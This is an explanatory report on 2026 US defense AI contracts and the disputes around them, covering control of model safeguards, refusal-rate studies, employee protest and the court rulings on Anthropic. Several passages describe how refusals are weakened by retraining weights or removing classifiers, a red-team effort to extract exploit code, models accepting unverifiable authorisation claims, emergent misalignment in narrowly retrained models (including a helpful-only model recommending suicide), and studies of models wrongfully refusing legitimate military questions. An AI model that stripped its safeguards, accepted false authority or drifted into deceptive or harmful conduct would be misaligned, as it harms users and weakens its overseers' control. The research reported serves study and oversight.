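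Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle sell cloud computing, so they may host other companies' models as well as their own. Two contracts could then cover the same system. The developer might promise to keep a filter while the cloud provider promises to adjust it, and an outsider wouldn't know which promise prevailed.

Nvidia and Reflection raise a different question, because Nvidia publishes open-weight models and Reflection plans to. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, which determine its answers. If the Department has an open-weight model on its own computers, it can train the model further to weaken or remove its refusals, without the vendor's help and without telling the vendor. It can also choose whether to run any classifier alongside the model.

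In that case, a clause requiring the vendor to adjust filters is mostly unnecessary, and a vendor's claim to "full discretion" would be meaningless. The vendor could still put limits in the licence, but it could not switch off a copy, and on a classified network it probably would not learn of a breach. This gives the Department more control than its arrangement with Anthropic, under which it ran its own copy of Claude but needed Anthropic to produce a version with different refusals.

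With open weights, the Department or a contractor still needs people who can retrain the model and test the result, and the best open-weight model may be less capable than the best closed one. But the customer alone decides what the model refuses, however the contract describes that decision. The May announcement doesn't say whether Nvidia or Reflection will supply weights. Warren wrote that Reflection had not released any model by July, so outsiders couldn't test what it had offered to the Department.

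In the table, "published" means the vendor or the Department released the wording, "claimed" means the vendor described a term without releasing its wording, and "reported" means the press relied on unnamed sources or did not show the text.

| Vendor | Permitted use | Stated limits | Control of safeguards | Veto | Form of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Published: "all lawful purposes" | Published: no intentional domestic surveillance of Americans; human control of weapons and high-stakes decisions where existing rules require it | Claimed: OpenAI has "full discretion" | Unknown; claimed right to terminate if the Department breaks the terms | Claimed: cloud only, with safeguards that OpenAI runs |
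| Google | Reported: "any lawful government purpose" | Reported: "should not" serve domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | Reported: Google must help adjust settings and filters on request | Reported: none over lawful operational decisions | Claimed: access to commercial models; location of the servers unknown |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Reported in February: all lawful use; published in May: "lawful operational use" | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Published: classified networks; details unknown |
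| Microsoft | Published: "lawful operational use" | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Published: classified networks; details unknown |
| Amazon Web Services | Published: "lawful operational use" | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Published: classified networks; details unknown |
| Nvidia | Published: "lawful operational use" | Unknown | Unknown; the Department, if it holds open weights | Unknown | Published: classified networks; supply of weights unknown |
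| Reflection | Published: "lawful operational use" | Unknown | Unknown; the Department, if it holds open weights | Unknown | Published: classified networks; no public model by July |
| Oracle | Published: "lawful operational use" | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Published: classified cloud networks |

### The analyst's request under both contracts

The analyst with the captured notebook asks how close an armed group came to making a nerve agent, and the model refuses. Under OpenAI's terms, the analyst's access to a model depends first on where the analyst works. OpenAI says the Department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use the service without a new agreement. Until there is one, an analyst at those agencies could not use OpenAI's models, though an analyst on the staff of a military command probably could.

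OpenAI's published limits don't forbid this request. The notebook belongs to a foreign group, and the analyst isn't asking the model to control a weapon or make a decision about anyone. OpenAI's cleared staff could therefore change a classifier that blocked the answer. If the refusal came from training, OpenAI could supply a new model that answers more questions about chemical weapons and still keep its promise not to supply models without safety training.

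If OpenAI objected, it could leave the classifier unchanged. By its own account of the contract, it would not have to show that the request broke any rule. It would have no obvious ground to terminate the contract, because OpenAI mentions termination as a response to a violation and the analyst hasn't violated anything. The Department might reply that it had paid for all lawful uses, and the unpublished parts of the contract would then matter a lot.

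Under its agreement with Google, the Department could ask for help changing the filter, and Google would have to provide it. Google could warn that the change might let through dangerous instructions, but it couldn't rely on the clause about intended use, which covers surveillance and weapons rather than chemistry questions. To refuse, Google would have to argue that the use was unlawful, find some protection in the unpublished text, or risk breaking the contract.

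A refusal trained into the model would be harder to deal with. Google says it supplies its commercial models, so the analyst might get the same refusal as a member of the public. Google could say that "safety settings and filters" don't include the model's training. The Department could answer that the duty is pointless if the model still won't respond. The press accounts don't show who would be right.

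Google would probably help with the notebook anyway. The two contracts differ more on requests that a vendor is likely to dislike, such as using location records the Department has bought to summarize where the residents of an American city go and whom they meet.

OpenAI's amended terms appear to forbid this, even if the officer who asks is trying to find out who has been following staff home from a base. OpenAI could block the request and, if the Department persisted, treat it as a breach. The Department could tell Google that it had bought the records lawfully and that an officer would review the summary, which is arguably appropriate human oversight. It could then ask Google to adjust any filter that blocked the request, and under the reported terms Google would have to help even if it objected.

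### The protest at Google

Google employees had tried to prevent the agreement. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, began organising against an "all lawful use" deal in February. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), he says that about 250 colleagues signed a private petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. In March, Dean signed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. According to a New York Times report that Turner quotes, Google staff's signatures on the brief made some officials worry that Google would agree to a deal and later back out.

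Turner also wrote 25 pages of possible contract terms. They would have ruled out untargeted profiling and autonomous targeting without human control, but allowed uses such as missile defence. A review body under the chief scientist would have advised on contracts, and each year the company would have had to tell its AI employees when it had overruled that advice. Turner says that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, referred the proposal to two senior policy staff, whose assessment Turner never received.

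On the day Google signed its agreement, employees sent its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reported more than 580 signatories, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, while Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reported more than 600. The signatories argued that Google can't monitor its models on networks cut off from the internet, so it would have to trust the Department not to misuse them. Turner signed too, although he thought refusing all classified work went too far.

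After the deal became public, Turner wrote on X that Google "can't veto usage" and had agreed to change its filters at the government's request. He called the ethical language "aspirational". His post shouldn't count as independent confirmation of the clauses, because Google never announced the deal internally, he learned of it from a chat group, and he doesn't say he read the contract. Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind scientist, wrote that he felt "incredibly ashamed", as International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reported.

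Google told employees in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. Its spokesperson told Axios that the company remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote that staying engaged with governments would help democracies benefit from responsible technologies, according to *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*, citing the Financial Times.

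Walker gives a reason to work with the military but doesn't explain why Google had to accept these terms. Turner makes this point at length, arguing that even if democracies need autonomous weapons to survive, Google could have offered its models for some uses and withheld them for others.

The company also described the deal as "API access to our commercial models", in a statement carried by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon*. An API lets other software send requests to a model. On an ordinary commercial service, those requests go to the vendor's computers, where the vendor can check them. Turner doubts that a commander would send secret plans to Google this way, and guesses that Google instead places servers inside an isolated military data centre. His guess fits what Anthropic said about its own lack of access, and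 Google's statement doesn't rule it out.

If he is right, Google also loses a way to catch a model that deceives its users. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it for signs of deception. Turner fears that a military data centre won't have people trained to do this. The Department could hire and train them, but none of Google's publicly known terms require it to.

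In February, Google withdrew from a $100 million competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms. Tom's Hardware reported that Google told the government it lacked the resources, but that internal records seen by Bloomberg showed the decision followed an ethics review. Turner takes this as evidence that the review process sometimes works. But the purpose of a drone competition is known in advance, unlike how a model will be used under a contract for any lawful purpose. Turner doesn't see how Google can weigh benefits against risks, as its revised principles promise, without knowing the uses.

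The protesters' main difficulty is that the Department could have turned to another supplier. Turner concedes that the Department would have rejected his terms and that xAI would still have supplied its model. He thinks Google could have refused the deal and perhaps formed a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic. A coalition might have worked in February, before OpenAI signed, but by late April it was probably too late.

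Employees also had less power than in 2018, when roughly 4,000 of them signed a petition and Google did not renew its Project Maven contract to analyse drone footage. Current and former staff told Nolan that layoffs and AI spending had weakened their position, and one former employee said Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists that employees had used for organising. Fortune (2026) reported in May that some DeepMind researchers had turned to unionising to regain influence.

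Turner resigned. He knew of only one other person who left because of the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security. Dean left Google in August. Turner welcomed this as consistent with Dean's pledge, but noted that no public information connected Dean's departure with the agreement.

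## Models built to refuse less, and what lowering safeguards does

On 8 September 2026, The Intercept published a contract document in which the Department of Defense asks OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates". The document, labelled "P00003", expands OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement. The government released the document under the Freedom of Information Act with much of the text blacked out.

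OpenAI and the Department deny that they agreed to this wording, but some evidence suggests they did. Both parties signed an expanded "P00003" on a separate page dated 6 February. The Intercept had requested only final, signed documents, and none of the files it received is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Department in the lawsuit confirmed that the document with the phrase was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew that confirmation and said the Department needed more time to investigate.

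OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the document appeared to be an earlier draft that the Department had proposed. He said OpenAI rejected the wording and the Department removed it before the parties signed. Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant in Under Secretary Michael's office, told The Intercept there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released files and the signed contract.

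The document is good evidence that the Department wanted a model that rarely refuses, because OpenAI attributed the wording to the Department in its denial. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI agreed. A draft and a final version of the same amendment could both carry the number P00003, so the signature page is consistent with either account. The government could settle the question by releasing the executed text. The Intercept is in a separate legal dispute with OpenAI over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT, but it printed the denials alongside the documents.

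Even a signed clause from 6 February wouldn't show what OpenAI accepted three weeks later for classified networks. The Intercept (2026) also obtained a version dated 27 February, in which the government completely redacted a section called "System Oversight". The released documents on xAI and Google have no such section. The redacted section might describe OpenAI's control of its safeguards or the Department's supervision of the system, and outsiders can't tell which.

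Evans also said in his statement that OpenAI's tools support legitimate national security work "while refusing uses that cross the red lines". So OpenAI wants its models to refuse some requests, and the Department says it has no interest in some of the same uses. The phrase "minimal refusal rates" covers both those refusals and the ones that hinder an analyst's work.

### What an overall refusal rate hides

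A wrongful refusal occurs when a model declines a request that the rules permit, such as an analyst's question about how close an armed group came to making a nerve agent. A missed refusal occurs when the model answers a request that the rules forbid, such as when an employee with no reason to ask gets the step that the group was missing.

In a hypothetical example, an office sends a model 1,000 requests, of which 950 are permitted and 50 are forbidden. Under a strict setting, the system refuses 76 permitted requests and 45 forbidden ones, for an overall refusal rate of 12.1 percent. Under a loose setting, it refuses 19 permitted requests and 20 forbidden ones, for a rate of 3.9 percent. The third row of the table adds a better system, also hypothetical.

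| System | Permitted requests refused, of 950 | Forbidden requests refused, of 50 | Forbidden requests answered | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict setting | 76 | 45 | 5 | 12.1% |
| Loose setting | 19 | 20 | 30 | 3.9% |
| Better system | 1 | 38 | 12 | 3.9% |

The loose setting wrongly refuses 57 fewer requests than the strict one, but it also answers 25 more forbidden requests. The better system answers far fewer forbidden requests than the loose setting and almost never blocks permitted work. Both have the same overall rate of 3.9 percent, so a buyer who saw only that figure couldn't tell them apart.

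A perfect system would refuse exactly the 50 forbidden requests, or 5 percent. Any system with a lower refusal rate must be answering some of them. If the Department rewarded a vendor for lowering its rate below 5 percent, it would be rewarding the vendor for answering forbidden requests, even if neither side intended that.

How readily a model should refuse depends on the work. An office that orders spare parts may get almost no forbidden requests, so a loose setting would do little harm there. In missile defence, one wrongful refusal could lead to deaths. Answering a request that the model should have refused could do as much harm if the answer helps someone make a weapon.

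The vendor and the customer may also disagree about which requests the model should refuse. If it refused to help the officer with the lawfully bought location records, the Department could count that refusal as wrongful under "any lawful use", while a vendor whose contract forbids such surveillance would count it as correct. They could therefore agree on every number in the log and still disagree about how many mistakes the model had made.

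### How often models refuse military questions

The most detailed public measurement comes from FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*. They work at EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions without help from AI. The questions had to be realistic, common and likely to provoke a refusal.

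The researchers put the 221 questions to 31 public models and three military ones. They sorted the failures into refusals, deflections (in which the model gives a generic answer or changes the subject), blank responses and statements that the model lacked the information. The table shows the results for some of the public models as percentages of all the questions. It leaves out the small share of answers in which a model said it lacked the information.

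| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 25.8 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 33.5 | 6.5 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4 | 54.6 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4 | 42.1 | 45.1 | 12.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2 | 45.1 | 12.8 | 2.1 |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2 | 95.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 1.8 | 98.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The differences between vendors are large. If the Department had behaviour like GPT 5.2's in mind when it drafted "P00003", its request is easy to understand. But GPT 5.2 would not refuse 95 percent of the questions a soldier asked it in a day, because the veterans chose test questions that they expected models to refuse.

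A model's refusal rate depends heavily on the questions and on the model's configuration, so a refusal rate in a contract would mean little unless the contract specified both. Claude 4.5 Opus refused 45.1 percent of the veterans' questions, 29.3 percent of 1,500 variations on them, and 76.8 percent of 1,047 questions that an OpenAI model had written. Grok 4.1 Fast refused 41.6 percent of the veterans' questions without its reasoning mode and 83.3 percent with it.

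The study's refusal test measures only wrongful refusals, which is an important limit when deciding how far to lower safeguards. The researchers regarded the veterans' questions as legitimate, so the test can't detect when a model answers a question it should have refused. A model that answered everything would get a perfect score. The test also doesn't check whether the answers are right. EdgeRunner has a commercial interest in showing that public models serve soldiers badly, although its own product did no better at first.

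That product, EdgeRunner 20B, is a version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b that the company trained further for military work. It refused 96.7 percent of the veterans' questions, against 97.0 percent for the original, so military training alone evidently doesn't make a model willing to answer them. After the company altered the model's weights to weaken its refusals, it answered 69.5 percent of the questions instead of 3.0 percent, and its performance on other military tasks fell by an average of 2 percent.

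FitzGerald and colleagues want future military models to reach zero refusals. This is reasonable for the requests they tested, but a model that never refused any request would also help an officer find out more about people who protested outside the base. The researchers could argue that a closed system should rely on the military's other ways of stopping that officer, such as access rules, logs and commanders, although these work only if somebody reads the logs.

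Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *ARMOR 2025*. They gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions, which they wrote from the law of war, the rules of engagement and the military's ethics regulation. One is about when an attack that will kill civilians is allowed. The highest refusal rate they list is 1.7 percent.

The two results are compatible. Johns and colleagues reviewed their questions by hand to avoid violence, so that a model wouldn't refuse merely because of an alarming word. Picking A, B or C is also easier than explaining a terrorist tactic in detail. Even so, Claude 3.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3 8B declined a few questions about when weapons crews may fire, apparently because of words like "engage" and "hostile intent".

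Wrong answers were the bigger problem in that test. The two best models, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o, each scored 95.4 percent, and the weakest scored 81.1 percent. A commander who relied on the weakest model would get the rule wrong almost one time in five, and no refusal would alert them to the error. Most of the models were small or old by the end of 2026, so newer ones may do better.

Neither study tested a model as configured on a classified network, and there appears to be no public test of one. Both studies used public models, which lacked whatever training, instructions and classifiers a government customer gets, so their refusal rates don't measure how often Claude Gov or OpenAI's classified service refuses.

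Claude Gov's behaviour is known only from descriptions. *A Tale of Three Contracts* (thezvi, 2026), a commentator's post that relies partly on private sources, reports that Claude Gov still had trained refusals and was not a "helpful-only" model, meaning one trained to help with everything. This fits Anthropic's claim that the model refuses less. The post also says that Claude Gov had classifiers that could block requests and that Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries. The California court's findings on the deployed copies contradict this, and they deserve more weight because the court had sworn statements.

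### Changing a setting and retraining a model

Claude 4.5 Sonnet's blank responses and written refusals probably have different causes, though both are useless to an analyst. FitzGerald and colleagues attribute the blanks to guardrails that run alongside the model, which a vendor could remove fairly easily for a military customer. Sonnet returned blanks for about a quarter of the questions it failed to answer. Removing the guardrails might help with those, though the model itself could still refuse some. To get answers to the rest, someone would have to change the model's instructions or training.

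A classifier typically scores each request and blocks those that score above a threshold. If an engineer raises the threshold, more requests get through, both legitimate and harmful. The engineer can undo the change in minutes. But moving the threshold doesn't make the classifier better at telling an analyst's request from a poisoner's. To improve that, the vendor has to retrain the classifier or the model.

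Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on pre-release tests, shows how much system instructions alone can reduce harmful responses. Anthropic gave the model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without system instructions, 94.67 percent of its responses did not facilitate the harm. With the instructions Anthropic uses on its consumer site, the figure rose to 99.53 percent. Harmful responses therefore fell from about 53 per 1,000 requests to about 5.

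The same instructions raised the model's refusal rate for harmless requests on sensitive subjects from zero to 0.34 percent. This is an excellent trade for the public, but an agency that sees mostly legitimate requests about weapons might weigh it differently.

The effect was larger in longer conversations. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model responded appropriately throughout in 60 percent of cases without the instructions and 94 percent with them. If a vendor hands over a copy of a model and an integrator writes new instructions for intelligence work, the protection from the old instructions disappears, even if nobody decided to remove it. A cleared analyst in distress could then be using a model that handles the conversation much worse than the public version does.

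Retraining can make a model both refuse fewer harmless requests and facilitate harm less often, or it can improve one and worsen the other. In Anthropic's tests without system instructions, Claude Mythos 5 refused 0.03 percent of harmless requests, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused 0.59 percent. Mythos 5 also facilitated harm slightly less often than Sonnet 5. Fable 5.1 refused no harmless requests but facilitated harm more often than either. Anthropic grades this test severely, and many of the responses it marked as harmful discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail. Still, a customer who looked only at refusals of harmless requests would pick Fable 5.1 without seeing that it facilitated harm more often.

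A retrained model needs testing on far more than the requests that prompted the change. Training adjusts the weights that produce every answer, so reducing refusals about nerve agents might also alter how the model handles a personnel file. The change also affects everyone who uses the retrained model, unless the customer keeps the old version for some of them.

### One model, two levels of safeguards

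Anthropic sells the same model with different safeguards to different customers. Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, is for general use. Claude Mythos 5.1 has identical weights but looser safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic offers it only to people and organisations it has vetted. At release, life scientists could apply for the looser biology safeguards, and Anthropic planned to add the looser cybersecurity safeguards soon.

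The first such pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, appeared in June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic would lift some safeguards for Mythos 5 and, in collaboration with the US government, deploy it to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The Department had designated the company a supply chain risk three months earlier.

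A screening program examines Fable 5.1's internal activity and flags anything related to cyberattacks. A separate classifier then helps determine whether to block the exchange. On most interfaces, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, handles blocked requests. Because the safeguards intervened throughout Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, the company concluded that Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on such tasks.

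With those safeguards off, the same weights did much more. In one test, the model had to turn known crashes in an old version of Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks, without some of the browser's usual defences. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts (98.0 percent), compared with 88.4 percent for Mythos 5 and 52.4 percent for Claude Opus 5, a less capable recent model. In another test, which used flaws in the engine behind Google's Chrome, Mythos 5.1 gained full control of the program in 222 of 410 runs.

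This is strong evidence that a vendor can detach some safeguards from a model and sell the versions with and without them separately. A member of the public who asks for an attack gets a response from Opus 4.8 or is blocked, while a vetted defender could get the full ability of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic doesn't need to train a second model for this and can withdraw one customer's access without affecting others.

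The detachable layer of classifiers also seems hard to get past from outside. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours and made more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to write attack code for publicly documented flaws. It never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions the testers did get one, but only after a second, weaker model had supplied the critical steps. These tests are of little use for judging what an operator with permission to switch the classifiers off could do, because that operator doesn't have to get past them.

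Even with "safeguards off", the model still refuses some requests, because the trained refusals stay in the weights that both products share. Anthropic's system card is inconsistent on this point, describing Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards" in one place and "more permissive safeguards" in another. Anthropic measured the 94.67 percent after removing the classifiers and the system instructions, so that figure mostly reflects the model's training. Anthropic also keeps a helpful-only version without the trained refusals for tests, but it isn't one of the two products.

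Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users or cooperating with misuse, and reasoned that Fable 5 would be similar because the underlying model is the same. This inference is fair for tendencies that come from training, but less reliable for what users experience, because a classifier can block a harmful answer that the model would otherwise give.

One tendency the pair share would matter to a military customer. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. An officer could write that the legal office has approved a search of location records, and the model would have no way to check. On a classified network, where most users are authorised for something, this readiness would prevent many wrongful refusals, but it would also make the model a poor safeguard against an officer who lied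 about having approval.

The paired products show how OpenAI could have met the request in "P00003" if classifiers caused the refusals that bothered the Department. But training probably caused most of GPT 5.2's refusals in the EdgeRunner test. If it also caused the refusals that bothered the Department, new instructions might not have been enough, and retraining can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects.

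### Side effects of narrow retraining

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow task could make it behave badly on unrelated ones, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. After they trained a model to write code with security flaws, it gave hostile or harmful answers to ordinary questions that had nothing to do with code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the trained model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6 percent of the time on a broader set of 48 fixed in advance, which is the better guide to how common the problem was.

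Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course. Most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared, so the model must have been learning something from the apparent reason for writing the code.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* offers an explanation. The researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that four unrelated kinds of bad training data had in common, and that existed before any of that training. The pattern seems to correspond to a persona, a character the model can adopt. After ordinary narrow training, 27.7 percent of the model's answers were broadly misaligned. Blocking the pattern during training reduced this to 0.0 percent. Adding the pattern to a model without such training made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned.

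If this is right, narrow training can bring out a bad character that the model had already learned to imitate. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the cause as contested, and adds that the kind of misbehavior depends on the training data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tend to make directly harmful recommendations.

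The effect also extends to honesty. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, on risky financial data. Its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 percent, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty raised the honesty score above its original level, but at least about a fifth of its answers were still misaligned, which a customer using only the honesty test would have missed.

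These experiments are only indirect evidence about government versions. The researchers deliberately used bad training data, while Anthropic says it built Claude Gov with feedback from agencies about legitimate work. A training example in which an intelligence officer asks about a captured weapon design and gets a careful answer looks more like the security course example than the secretly flawed code. Such training might not change the rest of the model's behaviour.

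*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also treats weakened refusals and emergent misalignment as separate failures. Either can occur without the other. For example, a model can become willing to answer questions about nerve agents without becoming deceptive. The paper's benchmark measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in a model before and after training, reports refusals separately, and pairs each harmful training set with a matched benign one. The Department could use the same design to compare a government version with the commercial model it came from and with another copy given an equal amount of ordinary training. Any change found only in the government version would probably come from the effort to make it refuse less.

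Such a test would need many kinds of questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment after narrow training is broad but uneven, so a model may do badly on some questions and well on others. They could partly predict which questions it would do badly on from its internal activity before the training. This might help testers choose what to test first, though predictions from laboratory models may not hold for a much larger one.

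FitzGerald and colleagues checked for side effects after weakening their military model's refusals. Besides military tasks, they used public tests of science, mathematics, following instructions and common misconceptions. The public tests are sensible checks for lost ability, but they wouldn't reveal whether the model had become more willing to deceive its user or to recommend something dangerous that nobody had asked about.

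OpenAI found a case of this in a model much closer to what the Department requested. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a helpful-only version of GPT-4o that the company used for internal evaluations. It sometimes recommended suicide to users who hadn't raised the subject. The researchers thought this behaviour was probably an unintended result of the helpful-only training, and found that further training on harmless text from people made it worse.

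They called the misalignment mild, and it occurred in a model that OpenAI used internally, so it doesn't show that a carefully built government version would do the same. The same researchers found that a few correct examples suppressed the emergent misalignment caused by insecure code, even when the examples came from a different subject. They warned that this might not work for other kinds of misalignment. Someone also has to notice the problem first, and a test of military questions would probably not have caught the one in GPT-4o.

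## The court rulings of August and September 2026

On 27 August 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the Department of Defense had acted illegally when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the Department could exclude Anthropic's Claude from its supply chain. Both cases arose from Anthropic's refusal to permit every lawful use of its model. They concerned determinations that Hegseth made on 3 March under two statutes that define a supply chain risk differently.

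### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

The California case concerned section 3252 of title 10 of the United States Code. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Congress wrote the section in 2010 out of concern that the global market in information technology had left the Department's networks open to attack. It covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" the system. The Department's 2012 instructions describe these adversaries as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

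The Washington case concerned section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The section defines "supply chain risk" as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product's design, integrity or operation (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*).

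A customer who fears that an American supplier will restrict its product would struggle to argue that the supplier is an adversary, but could much more easily argue that the supplier is a person who might manipulate the product. Under both statutes, Hegseth also had to find that excluding Anthropic was necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available.

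| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | District court, Judge Rita Lin | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, two judges to one |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest verb in the definition | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Claim of retaliation for speech | Accepted | Rejected |
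| Result | Designation set aside, with a permanent injunction | Exclusion upheld |

### The evidence about Claude

Neither court held a trial. In California both sides asked Lin to decide the case from the documents, and she called the government's record "slim". The government's whole rationale for the designation was in Michael's memorandum of 2 March.

The government's briefs repeatedly cited prompts that the commercial Claude had refused at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. An email in the record describes the problem as "almost resolved". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the agency suspected malice or even negligence, or that it disliked how Anthropic resolved the matter.

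The episode is poor evidence of a risk of sabotage. It does show that a vendor's training can unintentionally block legitimate government work, although the agency wasn't using Claude Gov. Such unintended blocking would matter more in Washington, where the judges considered the training's effects rather than Anthropic's intent.

The government also relied on a question that an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. The question is very weak evidence that Anthropic would secretly damage its own product. It might still worry a commander, even though Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, because a supplier that has doubts about one mission may have stronger doubts about the next.

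Michael claimed that Anthropic could alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic answered with sworn statements from its chief science officer and its head of public sector work. The government offered no evidence to the contrary and relied instead on the risk that a future version could be poisoned. The Department had been auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions but did not claim to have found any.

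The danger in the revised argument is much less urgent, because the Department decides when to install a new version. The Department could also have declined all further versions of Claude without designating anyone a supply chain risk.

### The ruling in California

Lin rejected the designation based on the statute's wording. In her reading, section 3252 addresses covert acts and hacks, while Anthropic had stated its limits openly and argued for them in contract talks. She wrote that a supplier doesn't become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or insisting on particular terms. Otherwise, the secretary could apply the label to any company he found arrogant or hard to trust, and the limits Congress placed on his power would have no effect.

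The Department argued that predicting supply chain risks is within its expertise. Lin accepted that courts owe the Department deference, but said that even the greatest deference could not help when it had no articulable basis for suspecting sabotage.

She also found that the Department had skipped required steps. Hegseth declared that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record discusses any. He sent six identical letters to congressional committees without the explanation the statute requires. The Department's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating the contract.

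The government called these errors harmless. A court can overlook a procedural mistake if it clearly had no effect on the decision, and the government argued that Hegseth was firmly committed to his course. Lin answered that Hegseth might have changed his mind with better information. Her answer is persuasive because the memorandum's main technical claim was wrong, and an official without a stake in the negotiation might have checked it.

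#### Retaliation for speech

The broadest finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. To win on this claim, Anthropic had to show that the First Amendment protected what it said, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that Anthropic's speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government could still have avoided liability by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

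The government argued that the Department would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract terms without speaking publicly. Lin disagreed, partly because the limits had been in force for two years while the Department praised Claude and gave Anthropic a security clearance. She also noted that no one raised a supply chain risk until the dispute was in the press, and that the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement.

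The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hegseth set his deadline on 24 February, two days before that statement, and made his threat conditional on the contract terms. A company that refused quietly might well have received the same designation on the same Friday.

The government's own words are much stronger evidence. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk grew as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and Hegseth's post accused the company of arrogance and "corporate virtue-signaling". The government's lawyers wrote that the Department, whatever its contractual rights, feared a secretly altered model. Lin concluded from this that Anthropic could not have avoided the punishment by accepting the terms on 27 February. Her conclusion is hard to reconcile with the ultimatum, in which Hegseth asked only for acceptance.

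The government asked Lin to apply the more lenient standard that covers governments acting as employers or buyers rather than regulating the public. She refused because the President's order and Hegseth's post had gone far beyond ending a contract. She added that Anthropic would have won under the lenient standard too. When she asked at the hearing whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President, its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

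Lin also found a violation of due process, because the government publicly labelled Anthropic a danger without first giving it a chance to respond. With that chance, the company could have explained that it had no access to the installed model.

#### What she ordered

Lin rejected the claim that the President had violated the separation of powers, and she ruled for several agencies on some or all claims because they had taken only interim steps or none. She otherwise ruled against the government, setting aside the designation and granting a permanent injunction to replace the temporary one from March. That earlier order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order*, had barred the agencies and anyone acting with them from carrying out the measures. It had been in place for five months, and the government had not shown that it harmed national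 security.

The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic, but it would not agree to an injunction against the ban. That refusal helps explain why Lin thought an injunction was necessary.

She did not order the Department to use Claude. As MeriTalk reported, the Department remained free to choose another vendor by lawful means.

### The majority in Washington

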